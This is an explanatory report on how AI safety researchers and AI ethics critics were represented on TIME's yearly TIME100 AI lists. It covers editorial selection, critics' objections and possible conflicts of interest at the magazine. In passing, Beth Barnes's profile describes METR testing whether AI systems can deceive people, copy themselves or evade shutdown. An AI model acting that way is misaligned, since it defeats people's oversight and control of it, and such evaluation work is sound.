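# How the inclusion of AI safety figures on the TIME100 AI lists was received

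## What are the TIME100 AI lists, and which AI safety figures are on them?

The TIME100 AI is a yearly list of the 100 people whom the American news magazine TIME considers most influential in artificial intelligence. The first edition came out on 7 September 2023, nine months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Later editions came out on 5 September 2024, in August 2025 and on 27 August 2026. TIME modelled it on the TIME 100, its older list of people in any field who have had a large effect on the world, good or bad. Company heads make up a large part of each AI list, but TIME has also named researchers and campaigners who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and others who think those warnings draw attention away from harm that AI does now.

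### How TIME chooses the names

The choice is an editorial one. TIME's editor-in-chief is Sam Jacobs, and Jacobs (2023), in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, described how the first list came about. Editors and reporters spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources, built up hundreds of nominations, cut these down to 100 people and interviewed nearly all of them. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor in charge, said TIME wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies who were working on ethical questions, and innovators using AI on social problems. Outsiders therefore had room on the list by design. A critic did not have to beat a chief executive on some common scale of influence to get in. (Jacobs also disclosed that TIME's owners had invested in AI companies.)

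TIME sorts honorees into leaders, innovators, shapers and thinkers. Leaders are mostly company heads, while innovators include artists as well as founders. Officials and advocates are usually shapers and researchers are usually thinkers, but the categories aren't strict. TIME listed Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as a leader in 2023, 2025 and 2026. In 2024 it listed him as a shaper, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2024).

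The sizes of the categories also changed from year to year. The 2023 list had 25 leaders and 27 shapers. Wu (2024), in *TIME reveals the 2024 TIME100 AI list highlighting key figures*, counted 15 leaders and 36 shapers the following year, which left more room for officials and advocates. By 2026 the four categories were almost equal, with 26 leaders, 25 innovators, 25 shapers and 24 thinkers, according to 智东西's *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面，华为何庭波共11位华人上榜* (2026).

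For the second edition, TIME (2024) reported in its editor's letter that staff had also consulted the previous year's honorees to find "the best new additions" to the group. Ninety-one of the 100 people were new. In its press release for the third edition, TIME (2025) again cited months of research and advice from industry leaders and dozens of experts.

The stated criteria for 2026 were a little different. Gizmodo's *Guess Who Didn’t Make TIME’s Top 100 People in AI List?* quotes Jacobs as saying that senior editor Ayesha Javed and her colleagues looked for people who "best represent the year's key storylines" and who, "in our opinion", had the most influence on them. These are separate criteria, since someone could represent a storyline without having had much influence on it.

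TIME doesn't provide scores or a formula for influence. A place on the list is evidence that the magazine's editors, after consulting people in the industry, thought someone mattered in AI that year. Losing a place is weaker evidence, because the editors seek out newcomers.

### Two groups of critics

In this report, an AI safety figure is a researcher, official or advocate known mainly for work on preventing severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The gravest concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it.

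TIME was covering the dangers of AI before it drew up its first list. Jacobs recalled that in March 2023 the magazine ran an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could be lethal, and that the essay came up in the White House press briefing room. Later that spring, TIME ran a cover on whether AI could end humanity.

Effective altruism (EA) and longtermism come up often in arguments about this group. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and it has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics. It bears directly on existential risk, because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. A person can work on AI safety without being an effective altruist or a longtermist,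 since anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within a decade or two has reason enough to worry about people already alive.

An AI ethics critic is a researcher or advocate known mainly for work on present harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance and labor exploitation. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, are leading examples. Ethics critics and AI safety figures both distrust the large AI companies, but they disagree, sometimes bitterly, about which dangers deserve attention first.

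### The 2023 list and how to count it

People are sorted into these groups below by what they were mainly known for in public in the year of the list. Anyone who runs a company that builds AI models is left out, and other company staff count only if their own job is safety or ethics. Signing the extinction statement is not enough to qualify, since Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also signed it.

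The first edition is the easiest to count. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) has 97 entries, three of them shared by two people, and the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune reprinted the names by category. Under the rule, ten honorees were AI safety figures. Four of them were shapers:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the Center for AI Safety
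- Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank
- Ian Hogarth, chair of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce

The other six were thinkers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio pioneered the neural networks behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley. Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team responsible for keeping more capable future systems under control.

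Thirteen honorees were AI ethics critics. The shapers among them were Buolamwini, Signal's president Meredith Whittaker, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, and Richard Mathenge, who organizes African content moderators. The thinkers were Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Abeba Birhane, Emily Bender, Kate Crawford, Deborah Raji, Rumman Chowdhury, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

Nobody from either group appeared among the leaders or innovators. Together they made up 15 of the 25 thinkers, so readers of that category would have encountered the dispute between them. The two groups had 23 people across the whole list. The Daily Tribune counted 43 corporate leaders and founders.

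Several of these placings are open to dispute. Dario Amodei, one of the few honorees to appear in all four editions, left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose. Anthropic, which he runs, is also competing to build the most capable models. The rule excludes him, but a reader who accepts Anthropic's stated purpose would include him, probably along with Daniela and their co-founder Jack Clark.

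Hinton's scientific reputation rests on work that made AI more powerful, but he counts as a safety figure because he left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak about the dangers, and by September most of the public knew him for those warnings. Much the same is true of Bengio, and both signed the extinction statement.

Narayanan and Kapoor shared one entry. Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 Artificial Intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) identifies Narayanan as a professor of computer science and Kapoor as a graduate student. They are best known for criticizing inflated claims about what AI can do. Much of that work concerns faulty systems that make decisions about people, which is a present harm, so under the rule they count as ethics critics. It would be just as fair to call them skeptics of hype and leave them out of both groups.

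| 2023 edition | Narrow sorting | Rule above | Wide sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety figures | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| AI ethics critics | 11 | 13 | 18 |

The narrow sorting drops Hinton and Bengio from one group and Narayanan and Kapoor from the other. The wide one adds five people to the safety figures: the two Amodeis, Clark, OpenAI's then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. It also adds five to the ethics critics:

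- Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights
- Kelly McKernan, an artist who sued makers of image generators
- Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher
- John Honovich, whose publication IPVM investigates the surveillance industry
- Sneha Revanur, the 18-year-old founder of the youth group Encode Justice

Which group is larger depends on how they are counted. Ethics critics lead by 13 to 10 under the stated rule, but a generous count of safety figures and a strict count of ethics critics put safety figures ahead by 15 to 11. Neither group was a token presence, and it would be hard to argue from these numbers that TIME favored one.

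### The later editions

For the later years what follows are names, and they do not add up to totals.

The 2024 edition followed upheaval at OpenAI, whose board fired Altman in November 2023 and soon took him back. Several senior safety staff then left. TIME wrote that safety concerns "animate many of the individuals recognized in this issue". Among the thinkers, TIME (2024) listed Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that May, and his new colleagues Amanda Askell and Chris Olah. Olah reverse-engineers neural networks so that people can understand them. TIME also listed Helen Toner as a thinker. She had been a member of the OpenAI board that removed Altman.

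TIME's press release (2024) adds Bengio; Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts; Cari Tuna, president of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety and EA causes; and Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *TIME Recognizes Elizabeth Kelly as one of the 100 most influential people* (2024) attributes her inclusion to that job and to her part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI.

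Beth Barnes is one of the clearest examples of an AI safety figure on the lists. According to TIME's *Beth Barnes* (2024), she left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems can deceive people, copy themselves or evade shutdown. She also worked with Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge to pause development past certain thresholds until the matching tests and safeguards exist. Barnes told TIME that fully autonomous AI without guardrails could pose "catastrophic societal-level risks".

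The most prominent figure on the ethics side was Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, whom TIME put on the cover. Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's effect on the climate at the company Hugging Face, was among the leaders.

Of the 100 honorees in 2024, 91 were new, so only nine returned from 2023. TIME names six of them as Altman, Dario Amodei, Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. Leike and Sutskever also appear on TIME's 2024 list, and 机器之心 lists the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the shapers, which brings the total to nine. All thirteen of the 2023 ethics critics were therefore gone a year later, as were eight of the ten safety figures, including Hinton, Yudkowsky and Russell. The editors favored new names, so these absences are probably little indication of how influential any of them had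 become, but the ethics critics on the second list were all new.

Sutskever is also hard to classify. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. The University of Toronto (2024) quotes TIME's description of it as at least the third AI company, after OpenAI and Anthropic, that industry insiders had founded on a belief of this kind. The rule excludes him for the same reason it excludes Amodei.

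Sixteen of the 2025 honorees, including Russell, had appeared on earlier lists. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) lists him first among the shapers, as co-founder of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Bengio was on the list for the third time. In the print edition's opening letter, TIME (2025) grouped him with Pope Leo XIV and the French minister Clara Chappaz as people warning about where AI was going. The letter also cites Russell's estimate that planned spending on AI could reach 25 times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project.

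The 2026 edition appeared at what Jacobs called an "explosive and divisive" moment, according to Reuters' *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026). Both Amodeis were among the leaders, and TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) also places Arvind Raman in that group. Raman is director of the US standards agency NIST and acting head of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the institute that Kelly had run. He counts as a safety figure more because of that post than his reputation.

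智东西 also reports that Sutskever was back, along with Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Zhou argues that AI safety should advance in step with AI's abilities. In March 2026 he set up a team to evaluate models from around the world and develop a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced ones. Since his laboratory also builds models, whether he counts as a safety figure is open to dispute, as it is with Amodei.

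The 2026 list included at least one famous campaigner against AI's present harms, Paris Hilton. Gizmodo notes that TIME chose her for her campaign against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. She does not count as an AI ethics critic under the rule used here, because the public knows her mainly for other things.

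## What did critics object to in the choice of names?

Most published criticism of the lists is about people TIME left out. In 2023, 2024 and 2026, writers complained that the editors had passed over people who build AI, and in 2024 and 2026 they also questioned the inclusion of celebrities. Critics rarely mentioned safety figures. There is a well-developed argument that people who warn of existential risk get too much attention, but it is about the press and the AI field in general, and its main proponents made it without mentioning the TIME100 AI.

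### The missing builders

The day after the first list appeared, Matthew Mayo, editor of the data-science site KDnuggets, wrote in *Time 100 AI* that two omissions kept coming up on Twitter. One was Andrej Karpathy, who used to run AI at Tesla and whose coding tutorials have a large following. The other was Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-inventor of a type of neural network that was standard in speech recognition and translation for years. Mayo would also have dropped several honorees, but didn't say which.

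Analytics India Magazine named nine people missing from the list and gave reasons for each. Besides Karpathy, they included David Silver, who led the project behind the first program to beat a top professional at Go; Ian Goodfellow, who invented an early method of generating images; and Ashish Vaswani, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. The magazine also noted the absence of two people from OpenAI, chief technology officer Mira Murati and Jakub Pachocki, a leading figure in the development of GPT-4.

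OpenAI had five people on the list, including Jan Leike, who worked on safety. Analytics India Magazine mentioned Leike's place just before it called Murati's absence conspicuous, but it did not argue that a safety researcher had taken a builder's place.

The complaint about Vaswani is weaker than it looks. Two of his co-authors on the transformer paper, Noam Shazeer and Aidan Gomez, were on the list, and both ran AI companies by then. That suggests the editors gave more weight to running a company in 2023 than to a technical contribution from 2017. Critics could fairly say that TIME neglected some of the researchers and engineers whose work the industry depends on, but not that it neglected the industry itself, since 43 of the 100 people listed were corporate leaders and founders.

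Critics of the 2024 list objected to the omission of Elon Musk, whom TIME had listed the year before as founder of the AI company xAI. *No 'Time' for Musk* (Herzlich, 2024), published in the New York Post, reported an uproar on social media. One user on X thought everybody on the list would agree that Musk belonged there. Another blamed his absence on bias and a "personal vendetta". Herzlich pointed out that TIME had included Musk's rivals Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

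Musk was on the 2023 list, and none of those three were. Nearly all the names in 2024 were new, so his absence could be explained without a grudge. That explanation is incomplete, though, because the editors kept Sam Altman and Jensen Huang for a second year and could have kept Musk. He was among the leaders again in 2026.

The same social-media users questioned TIME's inclusion of the actress Scarlett Johansson, the Bollywood actor Anil Kapoor and the YouTuber Marques Brownlee. Johansson did have a connection to AI, as she had accused OpenAI of using her voice for a chatbot without permission.

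The complaint was sharpest about the 2026 list, which left out Jensen Huang. He had been on every earlier edition, and his company Nvidia makes the chips on which developers train most advanced models. Its quarterly revenue had just reached $96.2 billion. Gizmodo found his absence conspicuous and noted that Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis were also missing, while the actor Ben Affleck and Paris Hilton were included. Affleck had founded a company that makes AI tools for film production, which Netflix bought for a reported $587 million. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026) also noted the absence of Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD. Nvidia's one honoree was Josh Parker, its head of sustainability.

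TIME clearly paid attention to hardware, which makes it harder to see why Huang and Su were absent. Tom's Hardware reported that the list included the heads of Broadcom, Micron and Cerebras, and senior figures from the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and Huawei HiSilicon. Gizmodo thought it understandable that TIME would favor pop-culture icons over companies that supply the industry's equipment, but the rest of the list doesn't really support that explanation.

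One objection concerns the word "influential", which covers different kinds of influence. The State of AI (2026), a commentary site, compared Hilton with Liang Mong Song of SMIC. Liang's decisions limit which chips China can make, whereas Hilton matters because many people hear what she says. The site also doubted the selection method, since a list based on recommendations from established people would partly reflect whom the field wants to see recognized. Such a method would tend to help well-connected researchers of every kind, and the site did not single out those who work on safety.

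### Coverage of existential risk

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has argued in detail that the press is too easy on people who predict catastrophe. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an extract from her forthcoming book, opens with TIME's cover on the end of humanity. Jacobs (2023) recalled in an editor's letter that the same cover went online days after the extinction statement.

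Weiss-Blatt argues that reporters readily quote predictions of extinction because frightening stories attract readers. A Guardian journalist reported that a piece on worst cases for AI had five times the readership of its companion on best cases. Reporters seldom add that many of the people making these predictions belong to effective altruism or to the rationality movement, an overlapping community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and tries to improve people's reasoning. They also seldom mention the donors. Weiss-Blatt holds three of them, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, responsible for the spread of hundreds of organizations devoted to existential risk from AI. Without this background, she argues, readers can't judge how seriously to take the warnings. She says journalists needn't denounce every such claim, but she wants them to report who is giving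 a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

Her essay criticizes or quotes several of the 2023 honorees, including the safety figures Yudkowsky, Dan Hendrycks and Ian Hogarth. It does not mention the list, but her test can still be applied to it. In its profile of Yudkowsky for the first edition, TIME (2023) made clear how extreme his position was. It reported that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 99% and that he had proposed international agreements under which governments could destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. The profile did not mention effective altruism or the donors to his institute.

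Weiss-Blatt's other charge is "false balance", in which journalists present two views as equals although the evidence strongly favors one. She made this charge against a documentary film in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026). She argued that putting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt describes as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction, was not balance. She also objected that the film left out some interviewees' more extreme proposals, such as a 20-year halt to AI development.

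This argument is about a film, but it could easily be extended to TIME, since at least nine of the interviewees Weiss-Blatt names were 2023 honorees, among them Yudkowsky, Hendrycks, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Altman. Extending it raises two problems. Being on a list of influential people doesn't imply being right, so TIME can include Yudkowsky without treating his forecast as equal to anyone else's. Yudkowsky also has the fewest academic credentials of the well-known safety figures, and the comparison with Li would look very different if it used Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell, who were all on the same list. Still, a profile in TIME adds to a person's influence whether or not the editors agree with them, which is presumably what would worry Weiss-Blatt.

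Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin advocacy group, make a broader criticism. In their position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with broad human-level abilities, receives "outsized attention" from optimists and pessimists alike. In their view, both camps treat its arrival as a given, so the public debates how to control it rather than whether companies should build it.

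Müller and Spielkamp are especially critical of longtermist arithmetic. An expected-value calculation multiplies the probability of an outcome by its value. If a policy has a 1% chance of saving a trillion future lives, its expected value is ten billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive and so outweighs any policy that helps only the living. Müller and Spielkamp reply that the probabilities are expert opinions, since nothing like AGI has happened before, and that the method has no place for rights that hold however large the benefit of overriding them. They also suspect that it favors dangers that are easy to model. Human rights abuses could weaken democracy until countries are unable to cooperate against any grave threat, and they consider this route to collapse about as plausible as an AI system with the wrong goals.

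The paper is about how societies distribute attention and money. It does not discuss the TIME100 AI, though its references include Yudkowsky's essay in TIME and a TIME article on Altman. It is milder than its title suggests, because AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously. An editor who accepted the paper's whole argument could still name Russell or Bengio, but would have more reason to also name people who work on accountability, several of whom TIME did include.

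### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have a more hostile account of the same people. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) presented it to general readers in June 2023, three months before the first list. The acronym is TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are related hopes of using technology to move beyond present-day humanity by enhancing people, creating self-improving AI, or settling and re-engineering the universe.

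Gebru and Torres explained why they group these movements together in a public conversation for Truthdig, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. When they tried to describe the individuals who had shaped the field, they found that the same people belonged to several of the movements. Their main example was Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher with ties to most of them. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and traces it to eugenicists of the early 20th century. On their view, the accelerationists who want to build AGI quickly and the "doomers" who fear it share a vision of a digital, spacefaring future, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru added that these ideas had been fringe a decade earlier and now had a great deal of money behind them, including hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists for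 Anthropic.

If this is right, including both safety figures and company heads adds little balance to a magazine's list, since both groups come from the same school of thought. That would be a serious objection to TIME's selection, but Torres and Gebru were discussing the AI field and did not apply the argument to the list.

Ozy Brennan answered them in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. Brennan grants that the concept captures something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. But Brennan thinks Torres makes the kind of mistake one would make by concluding that Republicans and Democrats have the same politics because they share assumptions about voting and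 free speech. Many effective altruists worry about AI but reject transhumanism.

Brennan also disputes the idea that concern about AI depends on tiny probabilities and trillions of unborn people. Those who worry generally expect advanced AI well before 2100. People who think it could cause extinction within 30 years have ordinary reasons to work on it, while others will put climate change or something else first, so the disagreement is mostly about facts. This is a good reply to Torres's philosophical objection, and it also weakens the complaint about longtermist arithmetic, but it does less to answer Gebru's point about funding. As Brennan observes, all social movements raise money, but one that raises much more than its critics can still crowd them out.

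The reply leaves the list aside, as the original argument did.

### The opposite complaint

Some critics thought the press favored AI ethicists over AI safety figures. Pirate Wires (2023), a technology publication sympathetic to the industry, complained that journalists loved no "AI ethicist" more than Gebru. It was writing about the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI systems, which Gebru had criticized as fearmongering. Pirate Wires thought this criticism absurd coming from someone who linked AGI to genocidal ambitions. It was also dismissive of Yudkowsky's proposals, but judged that he had written about AI risk for longer and more cogently than almost anyone, and had less influence on public opinion than Gebru.

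The Pirate Wires piece is dated 6 April 2023, five months before TIME published its first AI list, so it can't be a reaction to that list. TIME's earlier choices lend the piece some support, since the magazine put Gebru on its general TIME 100 in 2022 and her former colleague Margaret Mitchell there in 2023. But TIME had also published Yudkowsky's call to shut down AI development a week before the piece appeared, which could be read as evidence of the opposite bias.

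### How the 2023 profiles treated the dispute

TIME covered the quarrel between the two groups of critics in the first list itself. Its profile *Timnit Gebru* (2023) has a long paragraph on TESCREAL, including the alleged links to eugenics and the charge that believers would tolerate "rampant inequality, poverty, and worse" if that made safe AI slightly more likely. The list therefore contained both a profile of Yudkowsky and an attack on his movement's beliefs. TIME attributed the claims to Gebru and Torres but printed no reply from an effective altruist.

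Mitchell's contribution was less direct. When TIME asked in her interview for the AI list what kept her up at night, she named the culture that produces AI, which she called insular and lacking in women and people of color. She was angry at companies that promised to align AI with human values but treated the task as oversimplified mathematics and ignored how widely values differ. Alignment is a central aim of AI safety, so some of this criticism also applies to safety researchers, though she directed it at companies and didn't mention existential risk.

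*Margaret Mitchell*, Billy Perrigo's entry for the general TIME 100 earlier the same year, credits her with the view that AI is less powerful than many people claim, and that talk of it ending the world helps the companies that promote it. Her entry on the AI list does not address predictions that AI will end the world.

TIME's profile of Yudkowsky was unflattering in places. TIME called him controversial, mentioned that he had attended neither high school nor college, and recounted how his institute had changed its mission to "Death With Dignity" on 1 April 2022, when he put humanity's chance of survival at zero. It based its case for his influence on the audience he had reached, citing his TED talk, a White House briefing at which a reporter raised his TIME essay, and his podcast appearances, including one hosted by a Republican congressman. That standard makes it easier to see why he was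 on the list and Schmidhuber wasn't. As with Gebru, TIME quoted none of his opponents. It presented each side in its own profile without pointing out the conflict between them.

The safety figures differed in outlook, and Yudkowsky's 99% did not represent the whole group. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, reprinted part of his TIME profile in *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023). TIME found him more optimistic than he had been a decade earlier, because governments had become willing to listen.

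### Did TIME name too many safety figures?

Gebru objected to some of the names but didn't say which. *TIME100 AI Spotlights Diverse Leaders In AI Influencers List* (People of Color in Tech, 2023) quotes a tweet in which she said she was honored to appear with many friends and colleagues, but that the list also included, "as usual", "some of the worst people", whose influence she hoped would wane. Given her views, she could have meant Yudkowsky, but Andreessen and Musk were also on the list, and her criticism of the TESCREAL movements covers both people who want to build AGI and people who fear it.

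Nothing comparable has turned up from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist who scorns AI doom, from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, or on the EA Forum, where effective altruists discuss their movement. Short posts are hard to search for and some may well exist, but the charge that safety figures were over-represented on the TIME100 AI is poorly documented. Anyone who repeats it is probably applying a general complaint about the press to the list.

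The counts support this objection modestly at best. Under the rule used earlier, the 2023 list had 10 safety figures and 13 AI ethics critics, and even a generous count gives only 15 safety figures among the 100 people listed. Ten would be high given that safety researchers were a small minority of people working in AI, but it looks moderate given how prominent safety was in public debate in the year of the extinction statement.

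Someone who accepts the TESCREAL argument would count differently, grouping Andreessen with Yudkowsky and probably with Altman, Musk and others. This group would outnumber the ethics critics. But it would include both people who want to stop AI development and people racing to complete it, so its size couldn't show that TIME had given too much room to warnings.

By 2026 the warnings also came from people outside both groups. Max Tegmark, one of the original ten, was on that year's list (TIME, *Max Tegmark*, 2026). So were Liz Shuler, president of the American union federation AFL-CIO, and Senator Bernie Sanders. The State of AI considered this new, since the skeptics of 2023 had mostly been researchers and these critics had institutions behind them. Sanders told TIME that the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, had to stop, a position close to Yudkowsky's.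 Tom's Hardware complained that Sanders had made the list and Huang hadn't, grouping Sanders with Affleck and Hilton without mentioning his views on AI.

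## Do TIME's owner, sponsors and funded reporters have conflicts of interest?

TIME's owner, sponsors and funded reporters all have conflicts of interest, in the sense that each has a reason to want certain people to look good, whether or not they act on it. TIME's owner runs a software company that invests in AI developers. Companies that sell AI services sponsor the dinners TIME holds around the list, and a nonprofit with money from effective altruists has paid some of the magazine's reporters. No published evidence shows that any of these interests affected who made the list, although the case of one sponsor, Cognizant, looks awkward.

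### The owner's investments

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, and his wife, Lynne Benioff, have owned TIME since 2018. In the 2023 editor's letter, Jacobs disclosed that the couple had invested in AI start-ups and that Salesforce had invested in AI companies. He wrote that TIME had disclosed these investments "where relevant", but the letter didn't name the companies.

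Salesforce, Google and Zoom Ventures were among the investors in Anthropic's $450 million funding round, which Fortune (2023) reported three months before the first list. Salesforce's venture arm also joined mid-2023 rounds for Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, and Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models.

The first list included people from all three companies: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark from Anthropic; Aidan Gomez from Cohere; and Clément Delangue and Margaret Mitchell from Hugging Face. It also included Clara Shih, who ran Salesforce's AI division. At least seven of the 100 honorees therefore worked for Salesforce or a company it had funded. At least seven places on the 2024 list also went to people from Salesforce or companies it had funded, including four to people at Anthropic.

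The worry is that an owner with money in Anthropic gains when a respected magazine presents Anthropic's founders as influential and responsible, and that editors know this without being told. This has less to do with AI safety figures than one might expect. None of the ten on the 2023 list worked for Salesforce or these three companies, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to shut down AI development would have been terrible for Salesforce's investments. But a wider count of safety figures adds five people, three of them from Anthropic, and by 2024 Jan Leike, Amanda Askell and Chris Olah all worked there. It is reasonable to ask about ownership when TIME praises safety work inside a company Salesforce has funded, but ownership does little to explain why TIME named independent campaigners.

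TIME's 2024 editor's letter did not repeat the general disclosure. Instead, TIME put notes under individual profiles, including those of Dario Amodei and Salesforce's chief scientist, Silvio Savarese.

Salesforce had an interest in how Amodei's profile came out. In it, TIME correspondent Billy Perrigo credited Amodei with helping to establish the "scaling laws", the finding that neural networks reliably improve with more data and computing power. He wrote that Anthropic's newest model was, by some measures, the most powerful available to the public when it launched, and that "by all accounts" Anthropic's models were generally safe. He also reported that Anthropic was the first company to say publicly that it had given the British government's AI Safety Institute early access to a model. It was also the first, he wrote, to make a commitment like its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and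 Google DeepMind later followed.

Perrigo was more critical of the company's central argument, that people who want safe AI have to build and study the most powerful models. He wrote that this "may be true, but it's also good for business", and noted that Anthropic expected almost $850 million in revenue that year. The disclosure that Salesforce was an investor in the company comes at the end.

Perrigo's profile of Amodei shows little sign of favoring TIME's owner. Perrigo himself raised the most obvious objection to Anthropic. He quoted nobody who disagreed with Amodei, but TIME's 2023 profiles of Timnit Gebru and Yudkowsky didn't quote opponents either, and neither of them had any evident connection with Salesforce. Running one of the few leading AI companies is enough to explain Amodei's place on the list.

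The profile of Savarese is less reassuring. Writing for TIME, Katharine Gammon described Salesforce's Einstein GPT as "first-of-its-kind" and as "supercharging the work of sales teams". She repeated his argument for a benchmark that Salesforce had just released, and included no criticism of the company or its products. In the 2023 profile of Shih, TIME did discuss the risks of generative AI, but its examples were faults in ChatGPT, another company's product. The disclosure under Savarese's profile is useful because it identifies the magazine's owner, but readers still can't tell whether he would have made the list without that connection. One Salesforce executive a year isn't many for a software company of its size, though, and Microsoft had two among the leaders in 2023.

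Benioff does talk to TIME's editor about coverage. In Masters of Scale's *Marc Benioff*, a podcast interview from a few weeks before the 2024 presidential election, he said he had texted the editor that morning to ask whether some items went too far in one direction and whether TIME was keeping to "the middle way". He was answering a question about politics, so this is evidence that he has access to the editor, but not that he interfered with the list.

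In the same interview he called Microsoft's AI assistant a disservice to the industry and complained about "AI priests and priestesses" at the model companies who say AI is curing cancer. TIME had included the heads of Microsoft and its AI division on that year's list. His dislikes evidently didn't decide who got in, though any editor would have found it hard to leave Microsoft out.

Benioff also has a non-financial interest. ITU's *Co-Chair — Marc Benioff* identifies him as TIME's owner and as co-chair of a commission convened by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology. The agency's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, was an honoree in 2026. She is a plausible choice on her own merits because the agency works on AI governance, but TIME would have had good reason to mention the connection.

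No critic appears to have objected in print to the list over Benioff's investments. Jacobs himself made the clearest public statement of the conflict.

### Partnerships, sponsors and dinners

Jacobs also disclosed TIME's dealings with AI companies, but only in general terms, writing in the 2024 letter that media companies "like TIME" were partnering with leading AI companies to explore new business models. TIME had announced a multi-year content deal with OpenAI that June, and in July it joined a program in which the AI search company Perplexity shares advertising revenue with publishers.

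Sam Altman of OpenAI and Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity were both on the list in September. Altman had also been on the 2023 list, before the deal, so the deal can't explain that selection. Srinivas was new, as were most of that year's honorees. Jacobs predicted that the consequences of such partnerships would "likely determine who appears on next year's list". He presumably meant that they would change the industry, but the wording was unfortunate because his magazine was a party to some of the partnerships.

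TIME's events are better documented than its partnerships. The magazine has held a company-sponsored dinner in San Francisco within a few weeks of publishing each list.

| Dinner | Lead partner | Other partners |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Meta | none named |
| September 2024 | Cognizant | Northern Data Group |
| October 2025 | PepsiCo | Cognizant, General Catalyst, Qualcomm |
| September 2026 | Deloitte | Booking.com, Cognizant |

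The 2023 dinner honored women in AI, and TIME noted that only some of them were on the list. TIME's press releases for the 2024 list and the 2025 list (TIME, 2025) name the partners for those years and describe them as presenting the dinner, not the list. But The State of AI (2026) calls Deloitte the premier sponsor of the 2026 list itself.

Cognizant, an information technology services company, is the only sponsor to appear three times. It was the lead partner in 2024 and a partner in 2025 and 2026. Its chief executive, Ravi Kumar S, joined the list in 2025, and Cognizant's *Ravi Kumar S Recognized on TIME100 AI List* (2026) announced his second consecutive year. *Panelists Discuss AI's Potential Impacts, for Better or Worse, on the Economy* (Dodds, 2026) reports that he spoke at the 2026 dinner on a panel with Glenn Fogel and Bogdan-Martin. Fogel heads Booking Holdings, the parent company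 of another sponsor, so two of the three panelists represented companies that had helped to pay for the dinner.

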